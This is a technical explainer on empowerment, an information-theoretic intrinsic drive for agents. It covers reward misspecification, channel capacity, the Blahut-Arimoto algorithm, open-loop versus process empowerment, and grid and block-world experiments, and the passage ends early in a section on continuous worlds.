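# Empowerment as an alternative to reward design for autonomous agents, and the informational drivers of cognition

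## Why rewards carry assumptions, and the concepts the alternative uses

Empowerment measures how much an agent's possible actions can change what the agent will later perceive. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a person, a robot or a video game character. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure as a drive in *Empowerment* (2005). An agent that seeks out situations with high empowerment has a reason to prefer one place to another even when nobody has set it a task.

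*Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), begins by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes, even if they had no bottle to open. They probably don't reach this answer by imagining their whole lives with and without the corkscrew and comparing how well they survive in each. Salge and colleagues ask the same about being rich or poor, sick or healthy, imprisoned or free, and find a common element in the answers, which they call preparedness. All else being equal, it is better to be able to do more.

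The proposed explanation is evolutionary. Evolution favors organisms that survive and reproduce, but hardly any animal can work out how a given act affects its chances of doing either, so animals rely on stand-ins. An animal that touches fire pulls back because of the pain, without estimating its risk of death. A preference for keeping options open could be another stand-in, and an unusually general one, because the animal doesn't need to know what the options are for.

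### What a reward function leaves out

Designers of artificial agents often specify what an agent should pursue with a reward function, a written or learned rule that gives each situation or action a number. They build the agent to maximize the total. Whoever writes the rule has to decide which outcomes are good and how good each is compared with the others.

Suppose a robot carries medicines around a hospital at night. Its designer gives it 10 points for a delivery and subtracts 1 point for every minute the trip takes. One route runs through a ward and takes four minutes; the other uses a service corridor and takes seven. The ward route scores 6 and the corridor scores 3, so the robot goes through the ward and wakes the patients. If asked, the designer would gladly have given up 5 points to let them sleep, which would lower the ward route's score to 1. But the rule has no term for sleep,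 which has the same effect as including one with a weight of zero.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the general case. A reward function $r^*$ would represent the designer's preferences between outcomes exactly, but those preferences are complex and hard to specify, so the agent maximises a proxy $\hat{r}$ that only approximates them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses the term reward hacking for cases where the proxy rates an action in some situation far above its true worth. In the hospital example, the gap is 5 points, enough to reverse the ranking of the two routes.

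Learning the rule from people's judgements instead of writing it by hand replaces one source of error with another. The same paper classes learned rewards as proxies too, because the feedback used to learn them may be noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context. For example, if staff rate the robot's deliveries only during the day, their ratings will not teach it to account for sleeping patients.

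More careful design does help. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), the designer derives the outcome variables that matter from a description of the task, selects the terms of the reward, then fits the weights by asking people which of two results they prefer. A designer who went through the first stage with a night nurse would probably have found the missing variable. Some omissions are also harmless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that whether a gap is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions available, and the faulty rule would have worked in a hospital with only the service corridor. But the designer has to foresee which gaps will matter, and do so again for each new building.

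Klyubin and colleagues complained of this repeated labour in 2005. Designers make most utility functions (their broader term for rules that tell a system which situations to prefer) for one system and one task, and have to express the task in the function's terms every time. Living things partly escape the problem through homeostasis, the regulation of variables such as body temperature and blood sugar. But Klyubin and colleagues observe that only the mechanism is general. The choice of variables had to evolve separately for each kind of organism.

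### Drives that come from the agent itself

In psychology, intrinsic motivation means doing something for the satisfaction of doing it rather than for a separate result. In research on artificial agents, the term covers drives computed from the agent's own sensing, acting or learning, without reference to success at a set task. An early example is artificial curiosity, which rewards an agent for encountering things it can still learn to predict.

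Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, set four requirements for such a drive. The first is that it should be independent of any task, so that the agent has an incentive to act when it has no job and a way to choose between actions that would do a job equally well. In standard reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent learns by trial and error to collect a reward that someone else has defined.

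The agent should also be able to compute the drive from its own point of view. A robot cannot compute a reward for undisturbed sleep if it cannot tell whether a patient is asleep. Empowerment requires only a short-term forward model, which is the agent's estimate of what it will sense after each action.

The other two demands concern the body. The drive should apply to many combinations of sensors and limbs with little or no adjustment, so that an engineer can use the same formula in a wheeled robot and a legged one. But the values it produces should depend on the robot's body. If only the legged robot can climb a staircase to another floor, a useful drive would make the landing attractive only to that robot.

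An agent with a drive of this kind still maximises a number. Salge and colleagues call empowerment a pseudo-utility, which assigns a value to every state of the world. Formally, an agent that maximises it has a reward function like any other. But the values come from a single formula and from how the agent's body and surroundings respond to its actions, rather than from someone rating each outcome.

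### The perception-action loop

To write such a formula one needs a model of an agent in its world that makes no mention of goals. The usual one is the perception-action loop, the cycle in which sensing guides action, action changes the world, and the world changes what the agent senses next. It divides time into steps and has three variables at each step $t$:

- $S_t$, the state of the agent's sensors;
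- $A_t$, the action it takes;
- $R_t$, the state of everything else, including the parts of the agent's own body that affect what its actions do.

The state of the world, $R_t$, determines the sensor reading $S_t$, perhaps with some noise. The agent chooses its action $A_t$ based on $S_t$. The next state of the world, $R_{t+1}$, depends on $R_t$ and $A_t$, and produces the next reading, $S_{t+1}$. A fuller version adds a memory $M$, through which earlier readings can also guide the choice. In both versions, an action affects the sensors only through the world. For example, a robot that pushes a door will see an open door at the next step, provided the door was unlocked.

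The loop also determines what counts as doing something different. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two are the same to someone who looks only at which page is showing, but the reader can feel which hand moved. They define what an agent does entirely by what that agent perceives. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, this doesn't count as part of the patient's control, even if a neurosurgeon can see it happen. The measure can therefore be computed from the agent's own perspective, and the choice of sensors strongly affects how much control an agent has.

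### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Measuring how much of an action shows up in a later sensor reading is a problem of communication, and Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948 supplies the tools. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable $X$ before one observes it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that $X$ takes the value $x$, and entropy is measured in bits because the logarithm is base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since one can usually guess the result. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 bits.

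Mutual information is how many bits, on average, knowing one variable tells about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. Suppose one person lays a coin on a table, heads or tails up, and a second person reads it through frosted glass and gets it wrong one time in ten. Let $X$ be the side laid and $Y$ the side read. If the first person lays heads and tails equally often, the reading has an entropy of 1 bit. For someone who knows which side is up, the remaining uncertainty is that of the nine-in-ten coin, 0.47 bits. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if the glass were clear.

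Suppose the first person now calls out "heads" or "tails" and then tosses a fair coin. The result still has an entropy of 1 bit, but the call does not reduce it, so the mutual information between the call and the result is zero. An agent can therefore observe many different outcomes without influencing any of them.

Mutual information depends on habits as well as on the glass. If the first person lays heads nine times in ten, the figure drops to about 0.21 bits, and if they always lay heads it is zero, although they could have laid tails at any moment. Channel capacity removes this dependence. It is the largest mutual information between input and output over all ways of choosing the input:

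$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

In the frosted glass example, the maximum occurs when the person lays the two sides equally often, so the capacity is 0.53 bits however often they actually lay each one. An agent's empowerment is the capacity when its actions replace the side laid and its later sensor state replaces the side read. It measures what the agent could bring about, which may be far more than it ever does.

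Capacity also differs from mutual information, which is symmetric between $X$ and $Y$ and can be positive even when neither causes the other. Suppose an assistant looks at a coin that has already landed and presses a button marked with the same side. The mutual information between button and coin is a full bit, yet pressing the button has no effect on the coin. Salge and colleagues therefore require the channel to be determined by intervention, which means setting the input freely and observing what follows. Pressing the buttons at will would leave the coin unchanged, so the capacity from button to coin is zero.

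### Forerunners

The idea that agents benefit from keeping their options open is older than the mathematics of empowerment. Earlier versions included some judgement of what the options were worth, which the mathematics leaves out.

The best-known version is a maxim of the Austrian-born physicist and cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster. His lecture *On Constructing a Reality* (1973) argues that each nervous system computes its own stable reality, and that with this autonomy comes responsibility for what one does. It closes with an ethical imperative: "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." The imperative does not specify whose choices or which ones count. A birthday tribute, *happy 105th birthday heinz* (2016), takes him to have meant viable alternatives that suit the context, not options of any kind. He also did not intend the maxim as a rule to impose on others. His later address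 *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991) distinguishes moral codes, which tell other people "Thou shalt", from ethics, in which one can only tell oneself "I shall". A designer who builds the maxim into a machine is closer to imposing a moral code.

The German psychologist Rainer Oesterreich reached a similar idea in 1979 from the study of action. In Oesterreich's theory, as Meck (2013) explains it in *Komplexitätsmanagement als Kompetenzmanagement*, a person moves through a field of branching paths. Some steps have an outcome he called efficiency-divergent, which keeps open as many paths as possible, each with as high a chance as possible of reaching its goal. People can thus act sensibly and feel in control before they have settled on one aim. Salge and Polani cite Oesterreich for the claim that different actions should lead to perceivably different outcomes, which keeps the branching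 paths but omits the goals they lead to.

Animal experiments provided evidence that a lack of control is harmful. *From helplessness to controllability* describes how Russell Leaf and J. Bruce Overmier, two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, accidentally found that dogs exposed to 64 pairings of a tone with a shock later failed to escape shocks in a different box, even though they only had to jump a low hurdle. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier investigated the cause, and "learned helplessness" came to mean the condition of an animal or person who has learned that outcomes do not depend on what they do. Later work has reversed part of the theory. According to *Trauma-Informed Design of Supported Housing*, a review that covers the neuroscience of control, animals and people expect by default to have no control, and detecting control switches helplessness off. Because the dogs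 had every reason to want the shocks to stop, the experiments are good evidence that control over harm matters, but weaker evidence that control matters in general.

Klyubin and colleagues argued that sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more possibilities for action. They found a precedent in the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players began to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. Counting moves is too crude in general, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results. Channel capacity accounts for both.

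Their companion paper of the same year, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, states a demanding condition in its title. The hospital robot may have the same options at the end of its round whether or not it woke the ward, in which case a drive to keep those options open gives it no reason to take the longer corridor. Someone would first have to decide that the patients' options count too, or that the robot should have a noise sensor. Does keeping options open avoid assumptions about which outcomes are good, or does it move them into decisions about whose options to measure, through which sensors and how far ahead?

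## Defining empowerment, calculating it and acting on it

The decisions about whose options to measure, through which sensors and how far ahead all have a place in the formula for empowerment. They fix an action variable $A$, a sensor variable $S$ and a number of steps $n$. In the simplest case, the agent acts once and reads its sensors at the next step:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a_t)} I(A_t; S_{t+1})$$

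Here $p(a_t)$ assigns a probability to each available action. The formula gives the capacity of a channel whose input is the action and whose output is the later sensor state.

Many differences between situations only show up after several steps. For these cases, Salge and colleagues replace the single action with a sequence:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n; S_{t+n}), \qquad A_t^n = (A_t, \dots, A_{t+n-1})$$

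The number $n$ is the horizon. An agent with five actions and a horizon of two has 25 possible action sequences, and the calculation treats each one as a single large action. In this standard version, the agent commits to a sequence at the start and reads its sensors only after the sequence ends.

Empowerment counts only the sensor reading after the last action, so it does not depend on the states the agent passes through on the way. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) describes small worlds in which two states have equal empowerment at every horizon, although one of them gives the agent more control over the states it passes through. A less studied variant, interleaved empowerment, includes readings from before the last action.

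### Why the actions must be free

The channel used to calculate empowerment has to be causal, with actions set by intervention, because a correlation between actions and outcomes can suggest control that isn't there. For example, an assistant who presses a button to match how a coin has already landed seems to control the coin. Recording only what an agent usually does can also hide control that it has.

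A staircase light with a switch at each end is on when the two switches are in different positions. If a caretaker always moves both switches together, the light never comes on, so an observer will find zero mutual information between either switch and the light. But anyone who moves one switch alone will turn the light on. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, analyses the same structure using a logic gate whose output is 1 when its two inputs differ. An observer detects no information passing through the gate, but when an experimenter sets one input independently and takes its value into account, a full bit flows from the other input to the output.

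To exclude the influence of the agent's habits, *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) removes the agent's controller and studies the "empty shell" that remains. A random source, independent of the rest of the system, then chooses the actions, so any correlation between that source and a later sensor reading must result from the actions and their effects on the world. Physical intervention is unnecessary if the data include the complete state of the system at successive steps, as they do in a simulation, because one can then calculate the causal effect from observations alone.

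### Counting outcomes when nothing is random

In a deterministic world, each action has exactly one result. Once the action is known there is no uncertainty left about the outcome, so $H(S|A) = 0$ and the mutual information is just $H(S)$, the entropy of the outcome. Entropy is highest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely, and an agent that chooses its actions freely can make them so. Empowerment then reduces to a count:

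$$\mathfrak{E} = \log_2 |\mathcal{S}_A|$$

where $\mathcal{S}_A$ is the set of sensor states the agent can reach. Two outcomes count separately only if the agent's sensors can tell them apart.

The standard illustration is a robot on a grid that can move north, east, south or west, or stay where it is. Its sensor reports its location, and a robot that pushes against a wall doesn't move. On open ground, five actions lead to five cells, so its one-step empowerment is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. With two steps there are 25 sequences but only 13 reachable cells, because north then east leads to the same place as east then north. Empowerment is then $\log_2 13 = 3.70$ bits. In a dead end one cell wide, the robot can only leave or stay in one step, so its one-step empowerment is 1 bit.

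| Where the robot stands | Cells within one step | One-step empowerment | Cells within two steps | Two-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Middle of a long corridor | 3 | 1.58 bits | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| End of a long corridor | 2 | 1 bit | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Walled in on all sides | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

The dead end also shows why the definition includes a maximum. Four of the robot's five actions there keep it in place. If the robot chose all five equally often, it would leave only a fifth of the time, and the mutual information would be 0.72 bits. The mutual information is highest when the robot leaves half the time, so duplicate actions don't change its empowerment.

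*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) shows that maximizing over the weights on action sequences, instead of weighting them equally, matters more at longer horizons. Its example has three states and two actions. The agent can't escape one of the states, a trap, so the trap's empowerment is zero at every horizon. As sequences get longer, more of them end in the trap, so equal weights would understate the agent's choice in a neighboring state. The maximization gives no weight to the duplicate sequences that end in the trap, so it finds that choice at any horizon.

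On open ground, each extra step of lookahead adds less empowerment. The robot can reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives it 5.93 bits, about 60% more than in two steps. But Klyubin and colleagues point out that empowerment jumps when the horizon grows enough to include something that opens up new options, such as an object the robot can move.

### Noise and the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

Counting outcomes doesn't reliably measure empowerment when an action can have more than one result. Suppose a robot in front of a closed door has two actions. The first always leaves the door shut (outcome $x$). The second opens it half the time (outcome $y$) and otherwise leaves it shut. The robot can reach two outcomes but has less than 1 bit of empowerment, because either action can leave the door shut.

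If the robot uses both actions equally often, the door opens a quarter of the time, and the outcome has an entropy of 0.811 bits. The first action leaves no uncertainty about the outcome and the second leaves 1 bit, for an average of 0.5 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.311 bits.

The robot can do better than an even split by using the second action somewhat less, because that action is noisy. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972, finds the best proportions by repeated adjustment. It starts with any probabilities $p(a)$ that are all above zero, because an action whose probability is zero stays at zero. Each round has two steps.

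1. Score each action by how much its results differ from the average result:

$$d(a) = \sum_s p(s|a)\log_2\frac{p(s|a)}{p(s)}, \qquad p(s) = \sum_a p(a)\,p(s|a)$$

2. Shift probability toward the actions with higher scores:

$$p_{\text{new}}(a) = \frac{p(a)\,2^{d(a)}}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,2^{d(a')}}$$

The average score, $\sum_a p(a)\,d(a)$, is the mutual information for the current probabilities. The algorithm recalculates this average after each round and stops when it barely changes. The base of the power must match the base of the logarithm. Base 2 gives the answer in bits, and base $e$ gives it in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

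In the first round with the door, the average probabilities are $p(x) = 0.75$ and $p(y) = 0.25$. The score of the first action is $\log_2(1/0.75) = 0.415$. The score of the second is $0.5\log_2(0.5/0.75) + 0.5\log_2(0.5/0.25) = 0.208$.

| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score $d$ | 0.415 | 0.208 |
| Probability times $2^{d}$ | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| New probability | 0.536 | 0.464 |

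The mutual information rises from 0.311 to 0.317 bits. A second round lowers the probability of the second action to 0.441, and further rounds bring it down to 0.4. Both actions then score 0.322, so shifting probability between them would not increase the mutual information, and the capacity is 0.322 bits.

The equal scores have a geometric meaning. Each score is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, prove that empowerment, in a version where the agent can react as it goes, is the radius of the set of futures it can bring about:

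$$\mathfrak{E}(s_0) = \min_q \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s_0)} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(s_0)$ contains every distribution over future states that the agent can produce from $s_0$, and $q$ is the center of the set. In a noisy world, this radius replaces the count of reachable states used in a deterministic one. An agent has high empowerment if its options lead to futures far from the center, and therefore easy to tell apart.

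### What the agent knows about where it is

Every value in the grid table belongs to a particular cell. This is state-dependent empowerment, which conditions the capacity on the state of the world, $r$:

$$\mathfrak{E}(r) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S \mid r)$$

Context-free empowerment, by contrast, describes an agent that has no information about its current state. To calculate it, one averages the effects of each action over all the states the world might be in, then takes the capacity.

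Capdepuy compares the two in a world of three cells in a line, where an agent can move left, move right or stay. The agent has 1 bit of empowerment at either end and 1.58 bits in the middle. Suppose it is equally likely to be at either end and doesn't know which. Moving left will put it at the left end or in the middle, staying will leave it at either end, and moving right will put it in the middle or at the right end. Each action has two equally likely results, so the capacity falls to 0.58 bits.

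The staircase light is a more extreme case. If someone else sets the other switch at random and the agent can't see that switch, the light is equally likely to be on or off whatever the agent does, so the agent's empowerment is zero. If the agent can see the other switch, its empowerment is one bit.

Most agents are somewhere in between. They have a context $K$, meaning whatever they can work out about the state of the world from their sensors and memory before they act. Averaging over the possible contexts and states gives an ordering:

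$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{free}} \le \mathfrak{E}(K) \le \mathfrak{E}(R)$$

Extra knowledge about the current state never lowers average empowerment, since the agent could always ignore it. Klyubin and colleagues add that an agent's whole history of actions and sensor readings sets the limit on what it can know. An agent that uses empowerment to choose between situations needs some context, because context-free empowerment is a single number for the entire world.

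### From values to behavior

Once it has a value for each state, the agent can apply a simple rule. It considers every action available now, predicts the next state, calculates the empowerment of that state and takes the action with the highest result. If an action has several possible results, it takes the average:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{r'} p(r'|r,a)\,\mathfrak{E}(r')$$

Salge and Polani call this strategy greedy because it looks only at the next state's value. Suppose the grid robot is in a corridor, with a dead end on one side and a room on the other. With a one-step horizon, moving to the dead end would give it 1 bit, staying put 1.58 and stepping into the room 2.32, so it steps into the room. If all the cells around it there also have 2.32 bits, the rule doesn't favour any of them, and the robot needs a longer horizon or a way to break the tie.

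The agent calculates the value of a state by considering action sequences, but it doesn't carry them out. These sequences are easy to confuse with the actions it does take. The agent uses the distribution that attains the capacity only in the calculation.

Salge and Polani illustrate the difference with a cliff. An agent may prefer a place where it has the option to jump off, yet never jump. Suppose one side of the grid ends in a drop, and a robot that falls breaks, so that its sensors then give the same reading whatever it does. At the edge, its five actions have five different results, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits. A railing would block the jump, leaving four different results and 2 bits. The robot therefore has higher empowerment at an open edge than at a railing. The capacity-attaining distribution gives each of the five actions a probability of one fifth, including the jump, so a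 robot that used it as a policy would soon fall. Under the greedy rule, however, the robot compares the empowerment of the next states and does not jump, because the state at the bottom has zero empowerment.

With a two-step horizon, the edge becomes less attractive. The robot can reach nine cells from there, and all falls count as one outcome, so it has ten outcomes and 3.32 bits of empowerment. One cell further back, it has 13 outcomes and 3.70 bits. The edge is still better than a railing, where the robot would have 3.17 bits. Noise has a similar effect because a robot that sometimes slips may fall off the ledge, and Salge and Polani note that this moves it slightly away from the cliff. All of this depends on the forward model, since a robot whose model doesn't predict the effects of a fall has no such reason to stay back.

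Instead of following the greedy rule, an agent with a map of empowerment could plan a path to the state with the highest empowerment, although this is infeasible in most large worlds. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat the empowerment of each state as a reward and use a standard learning algorithm to find a policy that collects it. Their agent plans with fixed sequences of actions but reacts to what it sees when it acts.

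*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) scores each real action directly by the capacity of the actions that could follow it. This differs from the greedy rule when the agent can't predict where it will land. For example, an action might put the agent at either end of Capdepuy's three-cell line with equal probability. The greedy rule gives this action 1 bit, the average of the two ends, which assumes that the agent will know where it is before it acts again. Biehl and colleagues' formula mixes the two cases before taking the capacity, so the action scores 0.58 bits.

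### Having options and using them

How much an agent's actions actually affect what it senses depends on its policy, the rule by which it chooses them. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between actions and later states under the policy $\pi$ that the agent follows:

$$I_\pi(A; S' \mid s) = H_\pi(S' \mid s) - H_\pi(S' \mid A, s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s)$$

A robot on open ground that always goes north has an effective empowerment of zero, because anyone who knows its policy can predict its next position without seeing its action. If it chooses each of its five actions equally often, its effective empowerment reaches the full 2.32 bits. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this quantity on-policy empowerment and says it rewards actions with predictable results and a wide variety of next states. The paper stresses that empowerment proper depends on the state,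 the available actions and how the world works, not on the policy.

Ji and colleagues call the original measure potential empowerment, and use an example to show that maximizing it can lead to the opposite behavior from maximizing effective empowerment. They imagine a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. If the robot maximizes potential empowerment, it climbs to the top and stays there, because from there it could go down in any direction. If it maximizes effective empowerment, it learns different routes down and takes them.

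In a grid world with a key that opens extra areas, an agent using the potential version picked up the key and went to the center of the enlarged space rather than the center of the area it could already enter. Although it could have gone almost anywhere from there, it had no reason to go to any particular place.

Many methods for learning skills without a reward maximize effective empowerment, although some of the papers call it just "empowerment". A skill here is a policy with a label $z$, such as "go left", and the agent learns skills whose labels one could guess from where it ends up. Ji and colleagues define effective and potential empowerment in terms of skills instead of fixed action sequences, and measure the result at a random stopping time instead of after exactly $n$ steps. Potential empowerment is the highest effective empowerment that any set of skills could achieve from a given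 starting point. Skill-learning methods usually take the starting point as given, while maximizing potential empowerment means looking for a better one.

### Reacting along the way

The standard measure is open-loop, which means that the agent can't change a sequence of actions once it has begun. A closed-loop measure allows later actions to depend on what the agent has sensed in the meantime. In the staircase light example, suppose the other switch takes a random position after the agent's first action, in plain view, and the agent sets its own switch with its second action. The agent can turn the light on or off at will if it looks before choosing its second action, but it has no control over the light if it chose both actions in advance.

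Capdepuy defines context as information the agent has before it starts, and feedback as information that arrives while it is acting.

With feedback, ordinary mutual information gives the wrong answer. Suppose a lamp flashes red or green at random, and a robot presses a button of whichever color it has just seen. Its actions share a full bit with its observations, but the influence runs entirely from the lamp to the robot. Capdepuy replaces mutual information with directed information, a quantity that James Massey introduced in 1990 for communication channels with feedback. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, write it this way, with $O$ for the agent's observations:

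$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i}; O_i \mid O_{1:i-1})$$

Each term measures how much information the actions so far provide about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations provide. In the lamp example, every term is zero. Directed information never exceeds ordinary mutual information, and the difference equals the information that flows from observations to actions. Closed-loop empowerment is the largest directed information that any policy in a chosen set can achieve.

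In their 2013 introduction, Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios and to require much more computation. Nearly all the work up to then had used the open-loop version. Two of them later described a class of situations in which noise can push an agent into a state it can't leave, and feedback makes a large difference there.

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, change what the agent considers when it calculates the value of a state. Instead of fixed sequences, it considers policies that react to each reading:

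$$\mathfrak{E}_{PR}(s_0) = \max_{\pi} I(S_{T+1}; S_1^T, A_0^T \mid s_0)$$

Here $\pi$ contains one policy for each step, $A_0^T$ are the actions and $S_1^T$ are the readings along the way. In a deterministic world, process empowerment equals open-loop empowerment, because the agent can predict every reading from its actions and gains nothing by observing them. Both fall as noise increases, but open-loop empowerment falls faster.

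The main example is a bridge three cells long, with water on both sides, that connects a narrow strip of land to a large open area. Wind sometimes moves the robot to a random neighboring cell, and a robot that falls in the water can do nothing more. Many fixed action sequences that cross the bridge end in the water, so open-loop empowerment drops as the robot approaches the middle and recovers only on the far side. A robot that greedily follows open-loop empowerment therefore stays on the strip. Process empowerment, which assumes that the robot can correct its course after each gust, rises steadily across the bridge.

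Two other experiments combine empowerment with a ready-made controller that works only under ideal conditions. In the first, the controller drives a robot along a hallway and into a horseshoe-shaped obstacle. Without noise, both open-loop and process empowerment guide the robot around it. When a fifth of the moves are random, only process empowerment does. In the second, the controller drives the robot around a racetrack but steers it off the track at some points. At a noise level of a quarter, open-loop empowerment prevents almost no crashes, while process empowerment still keeps the robot on a workable path. Tiomkin and colleagues call process empowerment robust because it continues to guide the agent under noise and bad commands that make the open-loop version useless.

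A drawback of the formula is that it counts how well the intermediate readings predict the final one, even when the agent influenced neither. Suppose a coin lands at random after the first step and then stays put, whatever the robot does. The first reading predicts the second perfectly, so process empowerment is 1 bit, while open-loop empowerment and directed information are both zero. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that the measure includes the effects of noise. They describe a stricter version that would count only the actions, but they don't yet have an algorithm for it comparable to the one they use for process empowerment. Their experiments therefore change two things at once, and it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the robot's ability to correct its course.

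Process empowerment is also harder to calculate. Even the open-loop version requires comparing action sequences, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions and ten steps, there are almost 10 million. Process empowerment requires a response to every history of actions and readings that the agent might encounter.

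## Estimating empowerment in larger worlds, and the behaviour it produces

Researchers can calculate empowerment exactly only in small worlds. In larger ones they have to estimate it, which involves choices that exact calculation doesn't, such as how much noise to assume or which action sequences to skip. Some of these choices change what the agent does.

### Counting every outcome

Klyubin and colleagues first tried empowerment in 2005 with the grid robot in a 10-by-10 maze. With a horizon of five steps, the robot had 3,125 possible action sequences in each cell, few enough to check them all. In the resulting map, which Salge and colleagues reproduce in their 2013 introduction, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells). A robot on open ground could reach 61 cells, so the walls remove about a quarter of the options even in the best spot.

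Cells with high empowerment also had a shorter average distance to all the other cells, although the calculation looked only five steps ahead. In 2008 Anthony and colleagues found a similar relationship between empowerment and closeness centrality, a measure of how near a point in a network is to all the others. They tested it in a world with a movable box and in random networks. An agent that knows only its immediate surroundings may therefore learn something about its position in the whole world. But the relationship did not hold when the box was beyond the agent's horizon. Salge and colleagues add that nobody had worked out in general when the local value reflects the global one.

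Exact calculation also works in a noisy world if the world is small enough. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, by Jung, Polani and Stone, uses a taxi game on a 5 by 5 grid. A passenger waits at one of four marked places and wants to go to another. The taxi can drive in four directions, pick up or drop off, and when it tries to drive, it has a 20% chance of moving at random. The game has 500 states. Their three-step empowerment ranges from the equivalent of about 5 fully distinct outcomes to about 16.

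Empowerment was higher around a waiting passenger, and around the destination once the passenger was in the taxi, although nobody had told the agent that taxis should carry passengers. It was higher because the taxi could do something at these places that had no effect elsewhere. However, the destination's higher empowerment was partly due to how the game is programmed. The game resets after each delivery and puts the taxi back in the center of the grid, so dropping off a passenger also lets the taxi jump across the map.

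### Skipping action sequences

In 2011, Anthony and colleagues proposed impoverished empowerment, which lets an agent look further ahead by discarding most action sequences early. The agent examines all sequences of a few steps, keeps the ones that contribute most to its empowerment, and extends only those. If a robot with five actions keeps its 10 best five-step sequences and adds five more steps to each, it examines about 34,000 sequences instead of almost 10 million. A little noise improves the selection because it makes adjacent endpoints harder to tell apart, which favors sequences that end more widely spread. Without noise, two sequences that end in adjacent cells count for as much as two that end far apart.

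In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) sampled action sequences at random instead. Their agent acted in a world of blocks inspired by the video game Minecraft. It could move in four directions, pick up or place a block in any of the six adjacent positions, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. With these 12 actions and a horizon of 15 steps, it had about 15 quadrillion possible sequences. To evaluate a state, it simulated 1,000 random sequences, counted the different locations where they ended and took the logarithm of that count.

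In a deterministic world, a single sequence that reaches a location proves that the agent can get there, so the estimate is never too high. It is too low if the sample misses some locations. If a random sequence ends at location $s$ with probability $p(s)$, then $m$ samples will discover it with probability

$$1 - (1 - p(s))^m$$

If the agent samples 1,000 sequences, it will almost certainly discover a location that one sequence in 100 reaches, but it has only about a 10% chance of discovering a location that one in 10,000 reaches.

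The agent therefore tends to prefer states from which it can reach places in many ways. Salge and colleagues see this as an advantage because an agent with several routes to a place is less likely to lose access to it. The randomness also helps the agent leave states where every move seems to lead somewhere slightly worse.

The first experiment tested the same controller in three different bodies. Each agent started on top of five layers of earth in a space three blocks wide, three long and eight high, and acted for 1,000 turns.

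- An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the earth to build staircases, which gave it access to the upper levels.
- An agent that couldn't climb usually stayed where it was, since it would never have got out of a hole.
- A flying agent had no use for earth. It dug out the middle of the space and destroyed the blocks.

An observer could tell from the remaining blocks how the agent moved. Salge and colleagues also calculated how much empowerment each agent would have had in the others' worlds. The climbing agent and the flying agent could each build a world that suited it better than it suited the other. What counted as an improvement in empowerment thus depended on the agent's body, and an agent that improves the world for itself may make it worse for others who live there.

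In the second experiment, a stream of lava separated a climbing agent from the larger part of its world. Lava kills the agent, meaning it can no longer move. The agent typically took a block of earth from a safe distance, placed it over the lava and crossed within 50 turns. Because it followed the greedy rule, the agent never planned to build a bridge. Picking up a block seems to have increased its empowerment by giving it more options, and placing the block over the lava increased it again.

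In the third experiment, lava could spread from one corner over the whole surface. Runs with the same starting position ended differently only because the agents happened to sample different sequences. Some agents made an island in the lava, some dug tunnels, and some stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. In all three experiments the agent had the exact rules of its world, so it didn't have to learn from experience that lava was dangerous.

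### Continuous worlds

A pendulum's angle can take any value, so there are no discrete cells to count. If nothing limits the precision of its sensors and motor, every slightly different push has a distinguishable result, and channel capacity is infinite.

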